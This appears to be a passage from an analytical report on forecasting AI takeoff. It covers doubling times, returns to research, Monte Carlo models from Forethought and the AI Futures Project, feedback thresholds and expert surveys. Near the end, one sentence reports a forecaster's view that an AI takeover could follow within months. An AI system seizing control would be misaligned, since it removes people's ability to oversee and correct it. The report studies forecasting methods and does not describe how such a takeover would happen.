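| Horizon doubles every seven months | 3.8 hours in April 2026 | About 17 hours |
| Horizon doubles every four months | 10 hours in April 2026 | About 17 hours |
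| Index follows the trend of non-reasoning models | 146 in November 2026 | 174 |
| Index follows the trend of reasoning models up to June 2026 | 168 in November 2026 (90% interval 164 to 174) | 174 |

The 17-hour figure comes from Globaia, a website that summarises METR's data, and is just above the limit of reliable measurement. It implies a doubling time of just over three months. If Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval and the later record was only 16 hours, the doubling time would still be just over four months, so progress was faster than the seven-month trend in either case.

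All four forecasts were too low, but they cover overlapping periods and many of the same models, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than four independent errors would be. The forecast from the non-reasoning trend was off by 28 points, much more than the scatter around that trend would have suggested, because most of its data came from before the break.

The last forecast shows how quickly conclusions about the trend can change. In mid-August 2026, no model had beaten the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June, and the index was 2 points below the trend. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 6 points above the trend, at the top of the 90% interval. An analyst could have reported a slowdown in August and an acceleration three months later.

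The November record also reopens the question of whether growth has been accelerating steadily. The index rose by 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026. Reasoning models' trend of 14 points a year implies a rise of 13, while continued acceleration at the rate suggested by the 2021–2025 data implies about 18. One model is too little evidence to choose between the two, and part of the rise may come from a change Epoch AI made in 2026 to how it calculates the index. There is some other evidence of a recent acceleration. According to Globaia, METR estimated in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released.

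## How takeoff forecasts carry the uncertainty

A takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research. Published estimates of r, the returns to research, fall on both sides of 1. If r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even without more chips or people. This spread in the estimates makes some questions about takeoff almost impossible to answer but affects others much less.

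### Divergence near r = 1

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the Jones equation makes the growth rate of software efficiency, A, equal to θ·A^(λ − β) in suitable units. Because λ = rβ, this is the same as

growth rate of A = θ·A^(β(r − 1))

If A starts at 1, the solution is

A = [1 − θβ(r − 1)·t]^(−1/(β(r − 1)))

For r above 1, the expression in square brackets reaches zero at time 1/(θβ(r − 1)), and A becomes infinite. Physical limits would stop a real system before then. For r below 1, A keeps growing but its growth rate keeps falling. When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at the rate θ.

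The table assumes that β is 0.25 and that software initially doubles every 11 days. Both are median assumptions in Forethought's takeoff model.

| r | Time to a million-fold gain | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 months | never |
| 0.8 | 11 months | never |
| 1 | 7.5 months | never |
| 1.01 | 7.3 months | 18 years |
| 1.1 | 6.3 months | 22 months |
| 1.2 | 5.4 months | 11 months |
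| 2 | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |

The time until A becomes infinite is inversely proportional to r − 1, so lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 doubles it. Those two values could not be distinguished using any data set described so far. The time to a million-fold gain changes smoothly as r passes 1 and depends mostly on the initial rate of progress. A forecast of when software will reach a stated level is therefore much more robust than a forecast of when growth will become explosive.

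An average divergence time is meaningless if r could be arbitrarily close to 1, because runs with r just above 1 take so long that the average has no finite value. This is true even if the forecaster discards every run with r below 1. In a simulation, the average would depend on the number of runs. With the assumptions above and Forethought's range for r, each tenfold increase in the number of runs would typically add about four months to the average.

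Quantiles don't have this problem. Under the same assumptions, A has a 25% chance of becoming infinite within two months, a 50% chance within 11 months, and a 42% chance of never becoming infinite. Forecasters should report figures like these, including the probability that r exceeds 1.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value for each uncertain input, running the model, and repeating this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome.

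The model starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. The program draws four inputs.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress per doubling of parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
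| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution, and the other three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so r, for example, is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. After each doubling, the program lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit.

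Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. With the other inputs at their medians too, the next doubling takes about 3% less time. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so 11 years of progress correspond to 88 software doublings. After about 15 of these, r has fallen to 1 and software is doubling every nine days, but progress then slows. The first year contains about 35 doublings, equivalent to a little over four years of AI progress at recent rates.

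The full simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These results depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up, as a simple calculation that Forethought does not make shows. If software progress jumped by the initial speed-up and then stayed at that pace, with no further feedback, three years of AI progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6, because software accounts for only half of recent progress. That has a probability of 60% under the assumed distribution. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a probability of 17%. Both probabilities are almost the same as in the full model.

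The one-year results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down. The feedback matters much more over four months. Without it, the chance of three years' progress in that time would fall from 41% to 21%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five researchers guessed that such AI systems would speed up total progress between 2-fold and 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts to 10-fold for software alone. In interviews for another forecast, researchers said that working with a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%, and Forethought derives an estimate of 21-fold from this. A simple formula gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

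### How the range of r changes the result

The chance that r exceeds 1 depends more on the centre of its distribution than on its width. The table's first row uses Forethought's assumption. The second doubles the upper bound and halves the lower one. The third keeps Forethought's ninefold range but centres it on 0.5, roughly the value that Ho and Whitfill's allowance for experimental compute would imply.

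| Range of r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Chance that r exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% | 27% |
| 0.2 to 7.2 | 55% | 36% |
| 0.17 to 1.5 | 18% | 0% |

A forecaster who doubts the evidence and widens the range symmetrically will get almost the same chance of acceleration, but a higher chance of extreme acceleration. That is reasonable if the evidence is centred on 1.2. But the most important disagreement is about where the centre should be, and a wider range around the same centre does not represent it.

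One critic objected that the forecast is much more formal than the evidence for its inputs justifies. One input is a guess that better data could make learning at least 3 and plausibly 300 times more efficient than human learning. The critic asked why the upper figure was not 3,000 or 3 million, and worried that readers would mistake equations and simulations for evidence about the size of a takeoff.

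Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. The simulation lets others change the assumptions and see the consequences. Davidson conceded that the distance to the limits was especially speculative and that the chosen range was probably too narrow. When Davidson raised the upper estimate of possible gains beyond human learning from ten to sixteen orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changed.

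The simulation shows how the guesses combine, and dropping it would not make them any better. But the 57% comes from combining the chosen ranges, so a reader who disagrees with those ranges has little reason to accept it. Forethought itself rounds the result to 60% and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### A test of whether progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more outside inputs? Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

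returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with about 6.5 more index points, and a tenfold increase with about 15. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as a proportional increase in compute. Returns to research are 1 in their calibration because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

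The remaining term must then exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means one more index point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They estimate that switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would meet the threshold if it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. This gives a response of ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

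Other growth rates can reverse that conclusion. The table applies the paper's formula to the higher estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, and to research inputs that grow fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues do not make these substitutions.

| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Research inputs, per year | Returns to research | Effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
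| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |

With tenfold algorithmic progress and threefold growth in inputs, the threshold falls below 9%, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, or 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. And labour is only part of research. If it has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, making engineers four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

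The 6.5 may also be too high, because it is a pooled slope. Ho and colleagues' slope within model families was about a quarter lower than their pooled slope, and lowering 6.5 by the same proportion would raise the original threshold from 15% to 20%.

The calibration also leaves out some feedback loops that would make acceleration easier. More capable AI earns more revenue, which can be spent on more chips, and it can improve the software that runs AI systems as well as the software that trains them. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in their theory but expect the economic ones to be slower. Their test is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for deciding whether progress will accelerate.

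### Inputs that move together

Most of the inputs to a takeoff model are related, so drawing them independently can create combinations that make no sense. For example, if algorithms improved tenfold a year and each 2.7-fold gain added 6.5 index points, algorithmic progress alone would add 15 points a year. The index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so growth in training compute would have contributed almost nothing.

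For consistency, assuming faster algorithmic progress requires lowering the figure of 6.5 points per 2.7-fold gain. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold and the index rose 15.5 points each year. Tenfold annual algorithmic progress then implies 4.1 points per 2.7-fold gain and a threshold of 12%, while threefold progress implies 6.0 points and a threshold of 17%. These thresholds are much closer together than the 7% and 15% in the table, and both are above 9%.

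Forethought draws r and p independently, although both depend on λ and α. In its model, p = λα and r = λα/β, where α is the weight of labour relative to experimental compute. Forethought defends drawing r, rather than calculating it from draws of p and β, by arguing that historical growth rates provide direct evidence about r. If r is known to be 2, for example, a high p requires a high β.

That is a good reason not to draw β independently, but the other inputs may still depend on one another. The weight α also affects the initial speed-up. Forethought's simple formula multiplies the gain from 30 times as many researchers, 30^(λα), by the gain from researchers who think 30 times as fast, 30^α. The table shows the effect of changing α, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25.

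| Weight of labour, α | Initial speed-up | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 6-fold | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 15-fold | 1.2 |
| 0.67 | 38-fold | 1.6 |

If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the first jump is smaller and progress then slows, whereas without that bottleneck the jump is larger and progress accelerates. Drawing the jump size and r independently often pairs a large jump with a low r, or a small jump with a high r, which produces too many moderate outcomes. This doesn't change the chance that r exceeds 1, but it understates the chances of very fast and very slow takeoffs.

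The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The modellers specified correlations between the inputs that control how fast the two abilities improve, so early automation tends to go with fast takeoff in the forecasts.

The correlation has a large effect. When only research taste improves, 17% of all simulations have a takeoff at least as fast as the median in the group's earlier forecast, AI 2027. The share rises to 35% among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts that the correlation has the right sign, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips and might therefore be faster.

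### Exponents that change during takeoff

Even an accurate estimate of r today might not hold for long. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts above 1, progress accelerates for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to those limits, where r is the starting value and distance is measured in doublings. That fraction is 17% for r = 1.2, 50% for r = 2, and 72% for r = 3.6.

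This steady decline is a guess. Forethought says that returns might stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or fall much earlier because further gains require enormous experiments. A version of the simulation that starts earlier, with AI taking over research gradually, has a median r of 1.7, because researchers have used up fewer improvements by then, and more distant limits. In that version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

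AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training requires two processes whose resource needs add up, and AI can improve only one. Suppose each needs one unit of resources. Cutting the second process's needs tenfold lowers the total from 2 to 1.1, but cutting them to zero would lower it only to 1. A 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold gain. Progress would surge and then stall, even if AI kept getting better at improving the second process.

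A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite provides some evidence of this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

Holding compute fixed could also weaken the link between better algorithms and capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the available training compute limits how much algorithms can help, so progress eventually stops without more chips. But they point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to larger runs because compute kept growing. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

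The response of research effort to capability, by contrast, is probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent value could therefore be above 15%, even with an average of 9% since early 2025.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a further limit, the delay before an improvement appears in a new AI system that can do research. The paper uses a reproduction number R, like the one for an epidemic, to compare the extra research productivity from a small gain in capability with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but their growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay, however much research a company does.

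If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a small gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a delay of one month, it could double in under four months. Models that leave out the delay can therefore overstate the speed of takeoff, although Forethought found that allowing time to retrain AI systems hardly changed its results.

Burtsev also shows that R can pass 1 without any visible change in the pace of progress. Just above 1, amplification is slow and looks like ordinary acceleration, and it can end as research gets harder. A forecaster who waits for a clear bend in a capability curve might detect the change only after several development cycles.

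### Averaging over model forms

Drawing inputs at random accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but every run still uses the same equations. Forecasters can account for uncertainty about the equations by running several models and averaging their probabilities, weighted by how plausible each model is.

Forecasters should average the outcomes rather than the exponents. Suppose one model implies an r of 0.6, another implies an r of 1.8, and both are equally plausible. Under the growth assumptions from the first table, the models give a million-fold gain in 16 months and 2.5 months respectively. A single run with the average r of 1.2 gives 5.4 months, which neither model predicts.

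The chance of acceleration can vary widely with how the equations treat experimental compute. If AI labour could fully replace experiments, removing Forethought's reduction for fixed compute would raise its median r to about 1.6. With the ninefold range unchanged, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be 71%. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives 18%. If labour and experiments are strong complements, the chance of a lasting acceleration is close to zero unless ideas get easier to find. Weighting the three cases equally gives an average of about 30%, but nobody has good evidence for the weights, and Whitfill and Wu's two regressions support opposite ends of the range.

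Most models also represent only one company. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can sustain an acceleration even if none of them could alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its competitor's. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for a sustained acceleration. An estimate based on one company's data would miss this effect.

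The AI Futures Project runs one detailed model rather than formally averaging over model forms, and its forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown model errors and data shortages. Lifland also raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model omits AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Such adjustments can account for effects the model omits, but they depend on the forecaster's intuition.

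The AI Futures Project's history suggests that allowing for errors in the equations is worthwhile. Its new model puts the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, and the group attributes more of that shift to better modelling than to new data. In the old model, it had unknowingly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. Correcting that assumption and lowering the estimated help from early AI systems together account for about two years of the shift.

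The shape of the time-horizon trend matters as much. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing an accelerating trend with a plain exponential moved the forecast date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it forward to 2030. Kokotajlo concluded that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than new evidence about the inputs.

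In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added alternatives to time horizons for estimating when AI will automate coding. They extrapolated how much AI speeds up software engineers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. This tests whether the forecast depends on one measure, but the methods still feed into the same model of research.

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain and divides software and hardware research into many tasks. The share that AI can do rises with effective compute. A lower compute requirement therefore brings forward the automation of both kinds of research. With its median inputs, GATE predicts AI that can do almost everything by 2034.

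That single date doesn't include uncertainty about GATE's equations, and its makers do not claim that it models the period after full automation well. Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model has a similar design. Its original forecast for such AI was 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Critics of the *AI Futures Model* have questioned its size and its equations. One critic asked whether research taste keeps growing exponentially beyond the human range, so that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. A modeller replied that the model includes limits that slow this growth, and that the exponential is a good approximation near the human range.

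Comparing a complex model with a simpler one can test whether the complexity matters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33, and assumes neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and in most runs AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. The forecast of rapid progress in the 2030s therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed parts of the larger model. But both models extrapolate much the same growth in compute and algorithms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

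### Expert forecasts of acceleration

Surveys don't require choosing a model, because respondents can weigh arguments that no set of equations includes. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the growth of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance of this growth rate tripling by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

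Neither figure estimates the chance that r exceeds 1. A surge in chip spending could triple the growth rate without any feedback from AI, while a self-sustaining acceleration might begin too slowly to triple it by 2029. The medians also don't show how respondents combined their uncertainties, or whether they thought early automation made a fast takeoff more likely.

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap between two similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

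Individual forecasters have revised their views quickly in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, had lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. The first change is clearly based on measurements, but the second is largely judgement.

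A larger revision followed METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

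All of the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys the range of reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano foresees very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical.

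METR's estimate makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low, although it covers one company and a different measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about r, since a company whose research runs twice as fast because of AI could have an r of 0.8 or 1.2. At 0.8, the extra speed would fade unless the company kept adding chips or people, while at 1.2 it would keep growing. Burtsev argues that researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the slope of a capability curve, and need to measure, over several development cycles, how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find.
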